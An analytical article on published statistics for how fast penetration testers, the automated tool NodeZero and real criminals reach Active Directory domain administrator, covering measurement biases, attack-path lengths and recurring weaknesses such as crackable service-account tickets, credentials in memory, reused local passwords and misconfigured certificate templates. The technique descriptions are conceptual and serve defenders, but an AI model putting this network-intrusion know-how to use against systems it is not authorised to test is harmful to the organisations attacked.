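In 2019, Positive Technologies' testers usually needed about three days and never more than five. At one of the 23 companies, they needed 10 minutes. In the company's tests from July 2021 to June 2022, the average was five days and the minimum was one hour. In 2023, its fastest project took 6.5 hours and the others took one to seven days, but it gives no average for that year.

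The testers seem to have taken longer in 2021–22 than in 2019. If the average was five days and one takeover took an hour, some of the others must have taken more than five days, the maximum in 2019. Networks may have become harder to attack, but the firm had also changed its rules for choosing projects, and it may have tested larger companies or sold longer tests.

These times cover only the internal part of the attack. Getting in from the internet took the testers another five days and four hours on average in 2021–22, and ten days in 2023. At the testers' 2021–22 pace, an outsider would have needed about ten days for both stages.

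The NodeZero times come from a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that offers free automated tests to small companies that work for the Department of Defense. Horizon3.ai's chief executive, Snehal Antani, presented the median of 13 minutes and the minimum of 77 seconds in a conference talk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025).

The programme covered 200 contractors in 2024 and was due to reach 1,000 in 2025. Antani's figures probably describe the first 200, because they cover 20,000 hours of testing, which is also the total for the programme's first year. Horizon3.ai's press release *Horizon3’s NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory* (2025) could give the impression that the 77-second record comes from all 1,000 networks, because it lists the record alongside the expansion.

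| Source | Period | Minimum | Average or median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies | 2019 | 10 minutes | "Usually" about 3 days | Up to 5 days |
| Positive Technologies | July 2021 to June 2022 | 1 hour | Average 5 days | Not given |
| Positive Technologies | 2023 | 6.5 hours | Not given | 1 to 7 days, apart from the fastest |
| NodeZero, in Infosecurity Magazine | Probably 2024 | 77 seconds | Median 13 minutes | Not given |

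The 13 minutes and NodeZero's average of 14 hours to a critical impact can both be right, even though a critical impact often falls short of a domain takeover. The two figures cover different groups of customers, and a few very long runs can greatly raise an average. For example, if nine runs took 13 minutes each and one took nearly six days, the median would be 13 minutes and the average would be 14 hours.

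### What the clock measures

The time recorded to reach domain administrator depends on when timing starts and what access the tester has at that point. Positive Technologies measured its 2023 minimum "from the start of the internal pentest". Rapid7's clients rarely give internal testers a domain account, so a time measured from the start of those tests includes the time needed to get one. In the NSA programme, NodeZero gained an ordinary user's account in as little as 52 seconds. A human tester may need much longer to capture a password hash and crack it.

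Rapid7's testers spend perhaps 10% of a network test on reconnaissance, according to the Rapid7 survey for 2019–20. In an 80-hour test, that is eight hours, which are left out if timing starts with the first attack instead of the first day of the contract.

At one organisation in 2021–22, Positive Technologies' testers captured a domain administrator's account during the external test. The time from their arrival on the internal network to domain administrator access would have been close to zero.

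The end point can be just as unclear. Rapid7 describes a test in which its staff phoned employees of a law firm, posed as IT analysts and persuaded them to run a program that gave the testers access to their computers. The testers then worked out the password of an account in the Domain Admins group and contacted the client, who told them to stop making calls because they had already demonstrated the risk. In such a case, one firm might measure the time to domain administrator up to when the testers had the password, while another might measure it up to when they had used it.

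Testers don't normally stop when they control the domain, so the length of a test is a poor measure of the time to domain administrator. In 2021–22, Positive Technologies' testers took an average of nine or ten days (the firm gives both figures) to show that they could cause an event the client considered critical to its business, such as a theft of money. Some of these events didn't require full control of the domain. A tester pursuing one of them might leave the domain for later, even if an easy path to it was available, and the recorded time to domain administrator would then be longer than necessary.

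Times given in days can also be ambiguous. Five days is 120 hours by the calendar but only 40 hours of work at eight hours a day. Positive Technologies doesn't explain which it means, even when it gives an average of "five days and four hours" for external tests. Times for software don't have this ambiguity because it can run through the night.

Finally, no recorded time can be longer than the contract. If a network would take a tester twelve days and the client has paid for ten, the test counts as a failure. With a longer contract, the same tester on the same networks would succeed more often but take longer on average. Rapid7 assumes that the average engagement lasts about eight to ten days. If Positive Technologies' contracts are similar, its testers usually control the domain by about the middle of the test.

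### How failures drop out of an average

Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm runs ten five-day tests. The testers gain full control on day 1 in two tests, day 2 in three, day 4 in two and day 5 in one. They fail in the other two.

The firm can average only the times of the eight successful tests. These total 21 days, so the average is about 2.6 days. The two failed tests have no times to include, although their networks were probably the hardest of the ten.

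The median can include them. It is the middle value when all results are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle values if their number is even. Nobody knows how long the two failures would have taken, but it was more than five days, so they belong at the end of the list:

1, 1, 2, 2, **2, 4**, 4, 5, more than 5, more than 5.

The fifth value is 2 days and the sixth is 4, so the median over all ten tests is 3 days. It would still be 3 whether the failed tests had needed six days or six months. The median of the eight successes alone is 2 days, so using a median doesn't avoid this problem if the firm drops the failures first.

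An average over successes can make a weaker team look faster than a stronger one. If the same firm sent a weaker team that succeeded only on the five easiest networks, its average would be 8/5, or 1.6 days. If a stronger team also took over one of the two remaining networks on day 5, its average would rise to 26/9, or about 2.9 days.

This problem doesn't affect Positive Technologies' times much, because the firm reports that all its internal tests in these years succeeded. Its five-day average should therefore include slow cases as well as fast ones, at least among the projects it selected.

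Leaving out failed tests affects NodeZero's median far more. The totals in *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* work out to roughly 11.5 domain compromises for every 100 internal tests. If the results in the NSA programme were similar, nearly nine in ten internal tests never reached domain administrator, and the median over all tests would be "not reached".

The 13-minute figure measures how quickly NodeZero took over a domain when it could, so a vulnerable company may have very little time to react. But a company can't use the figure to predict how long its own network would hold out, because on many networks NodeZero may never take over the domain.

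Five days is about 550 times as long as 13 minutes, or about 185 times as long if only eight-hour working days are counted. NodeZero is probably much faster than a person at trying known attacks, but these figures can't show by how much. Positive Technologies' five-day average includes difficult networks, while NodeZero's 13-minute median probably excludes them. The NSA programme also serves small contractors, which the agency's Bailey Bickley described as having outsourced IT, few IT staff of their own and little awareness of good security practice. Many of Positive Technologies' clients are far larger.

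### Why a record minimum says little

The more tests a firm runs, the more likely it is to set a record. Horizon3.ai's factsheet *NodeZero Federal* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the NSA programme had over 500 participants and had run over 6,000 tests totalling 64,000 hours. That is a little under 11 hours per test. At the same rate, the 20,000 hours behind Antani's figures would be about 1,900 tests.

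Suppose that one test in 1,000 ends in a domain takeover within two minutes. The chance of seeing at least one such takeover in n independent tests is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If one test in 1,000 reaches domain administrator in under two minutes, the chance of seeing at least one such test is about 2% in 23 tests, the number in Positive Technologies' 2019 sample. The chance rises to 85% in 1,900 tests and over 99% in 6,000. A firm with thousands of tests would therefore very probably have a record of under two minutes, while a firm with 23 probably wouldn't, even if their testers were equally fast.

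The fastest times also tend to come from unusual networks. In the NSA programme, 20% of the first credentials that NodeZero captured belonged to domain administrators. An attacker who captures such a credential first doesn't need to search other machines. In some of its 2023 projects, Positive Technologies found domain controllers without the fix for Zerologon, a known flaw that let its testers gain administrator rights in a single action. A minimum time of a minute or two may mean only that one company had left a flaw like this unfixed.

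The shortest time in Positive Technologies' reports rose from 10 minutes in 2019 to one hour in 2021–22 and 6.5 hours in 2023. Each figure comes from a single network, so the rise is weak evidence that defenders are improving. One badly configured network in the next sample could bring the minimum back to 10 minutes.

It is also hard to tell what Antani's records measure. His list gives a minimum of five and a half minutes for "credential abuse", more than four times as long as the fastest domain takeover. Unless that takeover involved no stolen credentials, the two records must be defined differently or timed from different starting points. In another well-known result from the programme, NodeZero reached a research company's shared folder within five minutes. The folder held over three million files, some of them about nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. This was a serious exposure,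 but not a domain takeover.

### How quickly real intruders move

Security firms that investigate break-ins publish times for real attackers, but the best-known measurements stop well before the attacker has full control of the domain. The most widely quoted is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's first access and lateral movement to another system. For financially motivated criminals, the average in 2025 was 29 minutes and the minimum was 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* (2026) gives a similar average of 34 minutes, with a minimum of four minutes.

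Some headlines misreport breakout time as something more alarming. HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Weaponized AI Tools to Gain Full Domain Access*, reposted from another news site, claims in its headline that attackers gained full domain access within 30 minutes, but the article correctly defines the 29 minutes as the time until the intruder moves to other systems. it-daily's *Breakout time shrinks* claims in its headline that attackers breach networks in under 30 minutes, but breakout time starts only after they have got in.

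An intruder who has broken out may still have very limited access. For the tester who began at a meeting-room socket, breakout time would end at the second computer, and the tester would still have to find a domain administrator's credentials. Breakout and full domain control happen together only in special cases, such as when the second machine is a domain controller and the intruder already has administrator rights on it.

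The British security firm Sophos measures a later point in the attack, the first attempt on the victim's Active Directory servers. In its *Nowhere, man* (2026), intruders made that attempt a median of 3.4 hours after gaining access. The data cover 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

Sophos's median of 3.4 hours isn't a time to domain administrator either, because it stops at the first attempt, which can fail. Even if the intruder succeeds, full control would normally come some time later. Al Bawaba's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), which carries Sophos's announcement, describes the 3.4 hours as the time attackers need "to get to the AD server", without distinguishing an attempt from a success.

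CrowdStrike and Sophos both report that intruders have become much faster, but they calculate the change differently. CrowdStrike's "65% increase in speed" implies that average breakout time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes to 29. Sophos's 70% is the reduction in time. SecurityBrief UK gave the median in Sophos's previous edition as 11 hours, and the fall from 11 hours to 3.4 would be an increase in speed of more than 220% by CrowdStrike's method.

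Sophos's change may partly reflect better defence rather than faster attackers. About 69% of its cases came from customers whose networks it monitors continuously, and the median intrusion there lasted two days before detection. The median was five days in cases where Sophos's incident response teams were called in. If defenders remove an intruder on the second day, an attempt on Active Directory that would have come on the third day never happens. Slow attempts then drop out of the median, just as failed penetration tests drop out of an average, so attackers look faster.

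For the same reasons, we can't conclude from the 3.4 hours that criminals are faster than Positive Technologies' testers, who need days. The criminals' time runs only to an attempt, mostly at small organisations, while the testers' time runs until they have taken over the domain, often at large ones. The criminals also keep different hours from the testers, launching 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, according to Sophos.

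The time until data theft better indicates how long a fuller intrusion takes. In Sophos's cases, intruders who stole data did so a little over three days after the attack began. Positive Technologies' testers usually needed about as long to take over a domain in 2019. The two results measure different things, but they suggest that a real intrusion often takes days even when the first moves take minutes.

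Some thefts are much faster because the intruder never needs the domain. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group called SNARKY SPIDER that phones employees to take over their login accounts, then copies data from the company's online applications. The group has gone from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes without moving to another machine or gaining higher privileges, so there is no breakout time or time to domain administrator to measure.

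## How many steps does it take, and how hard are they?

In 2019, testers at Positive Technologies needed six steps on average to become domain administrator. The firm's average rose to nine in 2021–22 and about 11 in 2023, but these averages can include long paths at companies that also had short ones. At the typical company tested in 2021–22, the shortest path had two steps. The testers judged that an attacker with basic knowledge could have taken over the domain at 57% of the companies.

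### What the testers count

Positive Technologies counts an action as a step only if it yields data or privileges needed for the next one, so the number of steps usually equals the number of weaknesses the attacker exploits in sequence. A tester can search many machines without adding a step if the searches lead nowhere. Builders of cyber ranges have their own counting rules, so a ten-step range isn't necessarily harder than a six-step company network.

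A short path can take days to find, because the number of steps doesn't include dead ends. In 2021–22, the testers needed five days on average to take control of the domain, although most of the companies had a path of one or two steps. The testers may also have found a longer path first and the shortest one later.

| Period | Average steps | Does the average include getting in from outside? | Companies with an easy path |
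|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | Apparently not | 61% |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Not given | Not applicable | 81% |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 9 | Not stated | 57% |
| 2023 | About 11 | Yes | 38% |

A path with more steps isn't always harder. Paths inside a network are usually longer than paths into it, because the attacker has to move from machine to machine in search of a domain administrator's account. Many of these moves repeat a simple routine of logging in with a stolen password and looking for another.

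The shortest path at each company is a better guide to its exposure than the average path. Positive Technologies published the distribution of shortest paths for 2021–22. The last column below is based on an assumed sample of 28 organisations, the number that best fits the firm's percentages.

| Steps in the shortest path | Share of organisations | Number out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4 |
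| 2 | 43% | 12 |
| 3 to 6 | 32% | 9 |
| 7 or more | 11% | 3 |

The median is two steps, but the same report gives an average of nine, which is too high to be the average of these shortest paths. Even if all nine organisations in the third row had needed six steps, the three in the last row would have needed about 57 steps each to bring the average to nine. So the average must include longer alternative paths, or steps the distribution leaves out, such as getting in from the internet.

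One of the firm's cases from that year shows how simple a two-step path can be. The testers guessed an employee's password from outside and reached a server on the internal network. From there, they got a list of the domain's accounts and tried common passwords on them until one worked, which gave them a domain administrator's account.

### Why the rise from six to 11 isn't evidence of better defence

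The 2023 average includes the steps needed to enter the network from outside, whereas the 2019 average comes from tests that began inside. In 2023, Positive Technologies needed four steps on average to get in. Subtracting those leaves about seven, compared with six in 2019. The correction is rough, because the two 2023 averages don't cover exactly the same projects and paths, but it removes most of the rise.

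The average number of steps across all paths can also rise when the network hasn't changed. Suppose testers find two paths at a company, one of two steps and one of ten, for an average of six. If they then find a third path of 21 steps, the average rises to 11, but an intruder can still take over the domain in two steps. In 2023 the testers found an average of two paths per project, so one long path could easily make the average much higher than the number of steps in the shortest path.

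The company would be safer if it closed the two-step path. Positive Technologies' *Business in the crosshairs*, a study of 45 projects from mid-2020 to mid-2021, advises companies to remove the shortest paths first, because defenders have more time to respond if they detect an intruder who still has several steps to go. To show that companies had followed this advice, Positive Technologies would have to compare the shortest paths at the same companies over several years. The Zerologon cases show that some paths still had only one step in 2023.

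### How the testers grade difficulty

Positive Technologies grades each path as low, medium or high in difficulty by how much skill and how many actions it requires. A path is "simple", or low in difficulty, if the attacker needs only basic knowledge, publicly available attack code and automated software. One example from 2023 combined two known flaws in Microsoft's email server that both had public attack code.

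The difficulty grade depends partly on the number of actions, so difficulty and length aren't independent measures. In 2021–22, 57% of organisations had a path of one or two steps, and 57% had a path of low difficulty. These may well have been mostly the same organisations.

The difficulty grades are better evidence of improvement than the step counts, but still weak. In 2021–22, the easiest path was graded low difficulty at 57% of organisations, medium at 36% and high at 7%. In 2023, it was low at 38% and medium at 50%, which leaves about 12% for high. With samples this small, the fall from 57% to 38% could easily be chance, as could the fall from 61% in 2019. The fall from 81% in 2020–21 is less likely to be chance, but starting from the worst year exaggerates any improvement. The firm's clients and its rules for selecting projects also changed between these reports.

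The 38% figure is slightly doubtful. Positive Technologies writes in the summary of the same report that a low-skilled outsider could break into 63% of organisations and that a low-skilled insider could take over "a similar proportion". The chapter on internal tests gives 38% twice, including in the breakdown by difficulty, so 38% is probably correct. If the summary is right instead, easy paths were about as common in 2023 as in 2019.

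Older results were worse for the defenders. Alsop (2018) reported in *100 percent of corporate networks highly vulnerable to insider attacks* that the difficulty of reaching critical resources in the firm's tests was even "moderate" on only 7% of systems. But access to critical resources isn't necessarily the same as control of the domain.

Professional testers assigned all these grades, and they may underestimate how hard a path would be for someone else to find. Nobody gave beginners the same networks to see how many would succeed. The closest evidence is an anecdote in a post from the security training organisation SANS (2024). The writer, who had no experience at the time, worked on a test with an experienced colleague. The two followed instructions in a blog post from 2017, already years old by then, and gained domain administrator rights "relatively quickly".

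### The weaknesses that make paths short

Five weaknesses recur on the way to domain administrator. The percentages below mostly show how often testers used each one, not how many companies had it. Positive Technologies says its testers may not exploit a software flaw if they have a simpler or quieter option.

#### Weak passwords on service accounts

Programs such as databases log in to the domain with their own accounts, called service accounts. When an employee uses one of these programs, the domain controller issues a ticket and encrypts part of it with a key derived from the service account's password. Any user in the domain can request these tickets. An attacker can therefore collect them and guess the passwords on a separate computer, where the company's security software can't detect the guessing and wrong guesses don't lock the account.

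Positive Technologies obtained credentials this way at 61% of companies in 2019. At one of them, the testers collected about 4,000 encrypted tickets and worked out the passwords of 25 privileged accounts. Some service accounts have administrator rights on many machines, so a single weak password can take an attacker from an ordinary employee's access to an administrator's without a long search. A long random password would be impractical to guess, but people often choose short or common ones for these accounts and then don't change them.

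In 2021–22, the testers used the method at only 36% of organisations. Service-account passwords may have improved, but the testers may also have found an easier method, since they guessed or cracked other passwords at every organisation that year.

#### Credentials left in memory

Positive Technologies extracted credentials from memory at 68% of organisations in 2021–22. The tester in the meeting-room example used this technique to get from an ordinary machine to domain administrator.

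Windows has a group for powerful accounts that limits how their credentials can be stored and used. In 2019, the firm's testers found that companies rarely put their administrators in it. Antivirus software didn't stop the testers from copying the memory that holds credentials, and a client's security team received an alert about the copying only once.

#### Reused local passwords

An attacker may be able to use a shared local administrator password on other machines without working it out, because an older Windows login method accepts the password's scrambled form instead. Positive Technologies used scrambled passwords to move between machines at 93% of organisations in 2021–22.

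Microsoft's tool for giving each machine its own local password solves this problem only if the company also restricts who can read the passwords. In 2019, the testers found many companies where any domain user could read them. Reuse can be just as damaging between domains. In the 2020–21 projects, the testers took over as many as ten domains at one company, and Positive Technologies lists reused administrator credentials as one way to move between domains.

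#### Misconfigured certificate services

Users and machines can log in with certificates from Active Directory's certificate service, and templates determine who may request each kind. Some badly configured templates let an ordinary user request a certificate in anyone's name, including a domain administrator's. An attacker with an ordinary account can then log in as that administrator without knowing the password or searching the network for a machine the administrator has used.

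Rapid7's *PenTales*, an account of one internal test, shows how much a bad template can matter on a network with otherwise effective defences. Two consultants spent the first few days capturing scrambled passwords and got into several machines, but the client's security software stopped them from doing anything useful there. Some servers lacked critical patches, but the testers and the client agreed not to exploit the flaw because doing so had about a 50% chance of crashing the server. A flaw in a web application gave them access to another machine, but the client's monitoring team quickly cut them off.

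The consultants then stopped trying to avoid detection and tried to extract credentials from every machine they could reach. The security software blocked most of these attempts, but they got scrambled passwords from a few machines. They used one of those passwords to find a vulnerable certificate template and obtain a domain administrator's certificate. They later found a second template that any domain user could have edited to create the same weakness, so fixing only the first would have added just one step to the path.

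Weaknesses of this kind are easy to underestimate when each is rated separately. Positive Technologies rated few configuration errors as critical in 2023, but found that several less serious ones could together give an attacker control of the domain. In one case, the testers found a certificate service that accepted forwarded logins, tricked another machine into logging in to them, and forwarded that login to the service.

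#### Missing patches

An attacker who finds a machine with a serious unpatched flaw may not need a password. In 2019, Positive Technologies found that 30% of companies, or about seven of the 23, still had flaws that Microsoft had described in a 2017 security bulletin. Some even had flaws from an October 2008 bulletin. In the 2020–21 projects, the testers exploited software flaws at 41% of companies, mostly to gain higher privileges on a system they had already entered.

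Weak passwords make all five problems worse. In 2023, Positive Technologies guessed or cracked passwords in 56% of the internal paths to higher privileges. This worked at least once in 72% of all projects, internal and external combined.

### Which weaknesses persist

Recent evidence is strongest for certificate errors and readable credentials. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of simultaneous red-team exercises at two organisations, a government services body and a water utility. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the attackers took over the domain at both.

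At the government body, the testers combined a bad certificate template with a default setting that lets any user add machine accounts to the domain. They also found unencrypted credentials for service and database accounts. At the water utility, they found a service account's password in a configuration file for SCCM, Microsoft's system for managing a company's computers. The account had rights over a domain controller, so that one file led almost directly to full control of the domain.

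According to Antipov, USSC's testers also found mistakes in SCCM, along with the certificate errors and readable passwords they met in the first half of 2026. The Russian tests and the American exercises therefore found much the same problems in the same year. Criminals also exploit these problems. *Attackers Pose as IT Support on Microsoft Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two intrusions in which attackers gained privileged access by abusing certificate services and, in one case, copied company data.

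Missing patches in general remain common, but the 30% figure for the 2017 bulletin is from 2019, and the share may be much lower now. ITPro's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings Report for 2025* summarises Vonahi Security's analysis of over 50,000 automated tests, which named configuration weaknesses and poor patching as the main root causes. There is no equally recent figure for how often testers crack service-account passwords, though Picus Security's 2025 results show that crackable passwords in general are still common.

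Some of these weaknesses persist because they are default settings. NVISO's *Most common Active Directory misconfigurations and default settings* (2023), based on reviews at about 40 companies over two years, warns that administrators often don't know which defaults are dangerous. A setting can also become dangerous long after installation, as happened when researchers discovered how to abuse the default certificate templates. A company that patches promptly can still have these problems, because updates don't necessarily correct bad settings or remove excessive rights. Giagkoudakis (2025), in *Pentest story*, describes a test in which a simple misconfiguration and excessive privileges were enough to get from no access to control of the domain.

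Lack of staff is another reason these weaknesses persist. In *Why Active Directory weaknesses stay open for years*, Zorz (2026) discusses IT teams with only one or two administrators and reports that 27 municipalities hardened their servers in 12 weeks by working as a group. If small public bodies can do this, the weaknesses probably persist more because of a lack of time and attention than because they are technically hard to fix.

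### Actions that look like ordinary administration

In 2019, 47% of the actions in testers' attack paths looked like the normal activity of users or administrators. The percentage covers only actions that helped the attack along, not failed logins or other unsuccessful attempts, which might have been more conspicuous. The description in Positive Technologies' announcement, "almost half of all actions by attackers", is therefore too broad.

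The firm calls these actions "legitimate", meaning that Windows allows them and that an administrator might have a reason to perform them. They include creating a privileged account, sending requests to a domain controller and cloning a virtual machine. They also include copying the part of memory that holds credentials, which administrators rarely do. The 47% therefore includes some actions that could look suspicious, and the firm says that well-configured monitoring systems can detect them.

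In Positive Technologies' breakdown of these actions for 2021–22, collecting information about machines and software versions made up 36%, uploading files 17%, connecting remotely to other machines 12% and copying credentials from memory only about 5%. The firm's caption describes these as percentages of all attacks, but all the types add up to exactly 100%, so they are more likely shares of the legitimate actions alone. Most of the activity was much more mundane than copying credentials, and software that raised an alarm at every remote connection would be useless.

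An attack can still be detected when half its steps look normal. If the 47% applied evenly to the six-step average path of 2019, about three steps would look ordinary, and defenders would need to recognise only one of the other three in time. But the firm's testers were rarely noticed that year.

The two CISA exercises show how differently defenders can respond to similar attacks. The government body's security staff did not notice the attack. Normal business activity had set off thousands of false alarms, which hid the real ones. Analysts dismissed a genuine alert about the SCCM server because they couldn't find out who was responsible for the machine. The water utility's staff detected the first malicious programs as they ran and isolated each affected computer within 2 to 20 minutes. The attackers reached the utility's domain only after its representatives gave them a new foothold so that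 the exercise could continue.

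## What pushes the published figures up or down?

How vendors choose tests for their statistics tends to raise the published success rates, and limits on what testers may do tend to lower them. The largest upward influence is probably that testers can usually continue after the client's security staff notice them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sells no products and tests more than a hundred organisations a year, but its yearly results can't serve as an independent check because they don't show how often its testers gain full control of a domain.

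Whether a figure is too high or too low depends on what readers want to learn from it. Most probably want to know how often a competent criminal with a foothold would take over an ordinary company's domain.

### Which tests the vendors count

Positive Technologies chose "only the most informative projects" for its 2019 figures, and leaving out even a few failures would have raised its success rate considerably. If the firm had run 30 internal tests and omitted seven that failed, the true rate would have been 77% instead of the reported 100%, almost the same as Rapid7's 76%. There is no evidence that it did this. Its report on 2023 counted a company that had kept the testers out of its internal network, so the firm doesn't drop every failure. But that was an external test, so it doesn't show whether the firm leaves out failed internal tests.

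The firm also counts only clients that let it use their anonymised data, which could push the figures either way. A company that lost its domain in ten minutes may refuse out of embarrassment, which would make the published success rate too low. If well-defended companies are more secretive and refuse more often, the rate would be too high.

For 2023, Positive Technologies left out projects in which the client had significantly restricted the testers. This probably makes the published success rate higher than the average for all the tests it sold. But criminals don't follow such restrictions, so the published rate may be closer to the real danger than that average would be.

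Both firms have a commercial interest in making networks look weak. The Positive Technologies report on 2023 recommends the firm's own product for managing software flaws, and Rapid7 ends its 2019 edition with an advertisement for its technology and services. Each firm could raise its figures without inventing results, because it decides which projects to count and what to call full control, and outsiders can't check the client reports. Still, the incentive hasn't pushed every vendor's rate to 100%. Rapid7 published much lower rates and told readers that existing defences thwart its testers "somewhere around 15% to 20% of the time".

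### Advantages over a real intruder

Clients usually let internal testers into the network, so the success rate of an internal test is higher than an outsider's chance of taking over the domain. Rapid7's testers got from the internet into the internal network in about 21% of external engagements in 2018–19. If they had then taken over the domain at 76% of those companies, they would have succeeded in both stages about 16% of the time (0.21 × 0.76). The same calculation with Positive Technologies' 2023 figures gives 96%.

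This calculation is rough because companies that are easy to enter may also be easier to take over, and because Rapid7 counts phishing tests separately from external ones, although many criminals get in by phishing. But by this calculation, reading Rapid7's 76% as the risk from the whole internet would overstate that risk nearly fivefold.

Testers also have little to fear from the police. Rapid7's 2020 edition describes a rare exception, in which the authorities in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested employees of the testing firm Coalfire in September 2019 over a misunderstanding about the scope and legitimacy of their work, then dropped the charges the following February. A criminal has to hide from investigators as well as the victim's security staff. Having to hide probably slows criminals down more than it prevents them from reaching domain administrator, but none of the vendors has measured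 the effect.

### How often defenders notice

Rapid7's 2019 edition has the most useful detection figures. It was the first for which the firm asked its testers whether the client's detection and response were part of the test. Detection and response were a factor in only 52% of engagements that involved a network compromise. Rapid7 explains that there is little point in testing a client's ability to catch intruders if the client already knows it's poor.

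When detection was part of the test, defenders noticed the testers about 20% of the time before the testers had access to the internal network, and about 53% of the time afterwards. If both figures cover the same tests, defenders noticed the testers at some point in 53% to 73% of them, depending on how often they noticed them both before and after.

An ordinary company would probably notice a criminal less often than these clients noticed Rapid7's testers. The clients considered their detection good enough to test, and Rapid7 says its testers don't usually delete logs or cover their tracks, because that would make the final report harder to write.

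Testers may carry on after defenders notice them, and a rough calculation shows how much this could raise the success rate. If internal tests followed the same pattern, defenders noticed the testers after they had gained access in about 28% of internal tests (0.52 × 0.53). If each of those tests had ended at once, before the testers controlled the domain, Rapid7's success rate would have fallen from 76% to 55%, assuming defenders noticed successful and unsuccessful testers equally often. It would have fallen to 48% if they noticed only testers who went on to succeed.

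The real effect must be smaller than that. Some alerts presumably came after the testers were already domain administrators, and security staff who notice an intruder can't always remove them. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that clients whose detection wasn't part of the test would never have noticed anything.

CISA's two red-team exercises of 2026, at a government services body and a water utility, clearly illustrate this effect. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the testers used nearly identical methods at both. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the testers at the government body read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

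The utility's staff quickly shut the testers out, but the utility let them back in so the exercise could continue. According to GRC Report, the defenders caught some of the later activity too. A vendor would probably count both exercises as successes in its yearly table, for a rate of 100%. If a test ended when defenders shut the attackers out, the rate would be 50%. The utility passed according to the headline of Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, although the testers took over its domain too.

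Testers who try to hide usually seem to succeed. In Rapid7's 2020 edition, most red teams went undetected throughout, while defenders noticed ordinary internal testers somewhat more often after a compromise. But only six of the 206 engagements (2.9%) were red-team exercises.

Real intruders often go unnoticed as well. In 21% of its 2023 projects, Positive Technologies found signs of an earlier break-in, such as scripts for controlling a server remotely or altered configuration files. During earlier external tests, it had also found traces of old attacks that the clients' security teams hadn't detected at the time. So the special conditions of a test don't fully explain the poor detection that testers report.

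### What holds testers back

The ban on disruptive actions limits some testers more than others. Positive Technologies' testers rarely attack certain helper protocols, including the ones that let the tester in the meeting-room example capture a scrambled password. In 2019, the firm found these protocols insecure at 94% of the companies where it analysed network traffic. Rapid7's testers, who have fewer reservations about attacking them, used logins captured in this way in about 15% of engagements in 2018–19, down from 26% in the previous year's report.

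This restraint can't have lowered Positive Technologies' 2019 success rate, since its testers took over every domain anyway, but it may have made their attacks longer and slower. At other firms, a similar restriction could decide whether a test succeeds. In the Rapid7 case where the testers and the client agreed not to exploit a flaw that might crash a server, the testers would have failed if they hadn't later found a vulnerable certificate template.

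Clients also forbid testers to cause outages on purpose, but this rule probably has little effect on the success rate. Rapid7 explains that most ransomware criminals gain access to a system before they encrypt its data. The ban prevents testers from imitating the encryption, but they can still try to reach domain administrator.

Deadlines also lower the success rate, because a test that runs out of time counts as a failure. They matter especially when the tester has to crack hashed passwords, since a password cracked after the contract ends can't be used in the test.

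In 2023, CISA spent eight months attacking a US federal agency, far longer than a commercial test usually lasts. It was imitating a foreign government's hackers and did not warn the agency's defenders. According to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024), the testers first broke into a group of servers running Solaris, an operating system unrelated to Windows, through an unpatched web server. They then got into the Windows network separately, by phishing, and gained full access to the domain. In a two-week test, they might have had only the first break-in to report.

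Limits on scope have the same effect as deadlines, but no vendor publishes success rates for restricted and unrestricted tests side by side, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Who buys a test

Companies that pay for a test may care more about security than those that don't, in which case test results would make the average network look safer than it is. Rapid7 suspects that clients who order red-team exercises are already well defended. It also encourages clients to fix the most common weaknesses before a test, which makes their networks harder to attack. This preparation is easiest in industries where regulations require tests at regular intervals.

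But many of Rapid7's clients evidently didn't prepare. The firm writes that about 30% of organisations were still vulnerable in 2019 to old, well-known flaws such as the one Microsoft fixed in 2017. Some companies may buy a test mainly because a regulator or customer demands it. Of Rapid7's 160 clients in 2018–19, 39 were in finance, a heavily regulated industry. Companies that buy tests are therefore probably somewhat better defended than average, but not by enough to make the published rates useless for other companies.

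Repeated testing should also lower the success rate, because clients fix what the testers find. Positive Technologies writes that the one company that kept its testers out of the internal network in 2023 had been tested several times before and had worked hard to correct its mistakes. The testers still found a way to reach a database with the personal data of more than 460,000 users.

One company is weak evidence, and it succeeded at keeping outsiders out rather than at protecting its domain from someone already inside. Positive Technologies also promotes year-long, staged tests, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the benefits of repeated testing. The aerospace supplier that used NodeZero is a better example, because the same software compromised far fewer machines on its internal network after the repairs.

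### CISA's yearly results

CISA's Risk and Vulnerability Assessments are the closest public equivalent of the vendors' tests. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2023), CISA's report on one assessment, defines them as two-week penetration tests, with one week for external testing and one for the internal network. CISA assesses federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators, and state and local governments.

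CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), an infographic on the US government's 2023 fiscal year, gives a percentage for each attack technique. These percentages are not success rates, although the infographic calls each one "the success rate for that technique across 145 RVA assessments". (An announcement by CISA (2024) counts 143 assessments.) For example, the figure for getting into a network by logging in with a valid account is 41.28%.

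CISA's figure of 41.28% for valid accounts is a share of the recorded successes in getting into a network, not a share of the 145 assessments. One assessment out of 145 would be 0.69%, but the infographic lists several techniques at 0.31%. The percentages for getting into a network also add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and all fit a total of 327 recorded successes, of which one would be 0.31% and 135 would be 41.28%. CISA's testers may have used a valid account to get in in as many as 93% of the assessments (135 of 145), or in far fewer if they often recorded several such successes at the same organisation.

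The percentages for gaining higher privileges have the same limitation. They count only successes, so they show which methods worked but not how often the testers failed. They also don't show whether the testers became domain administrators.

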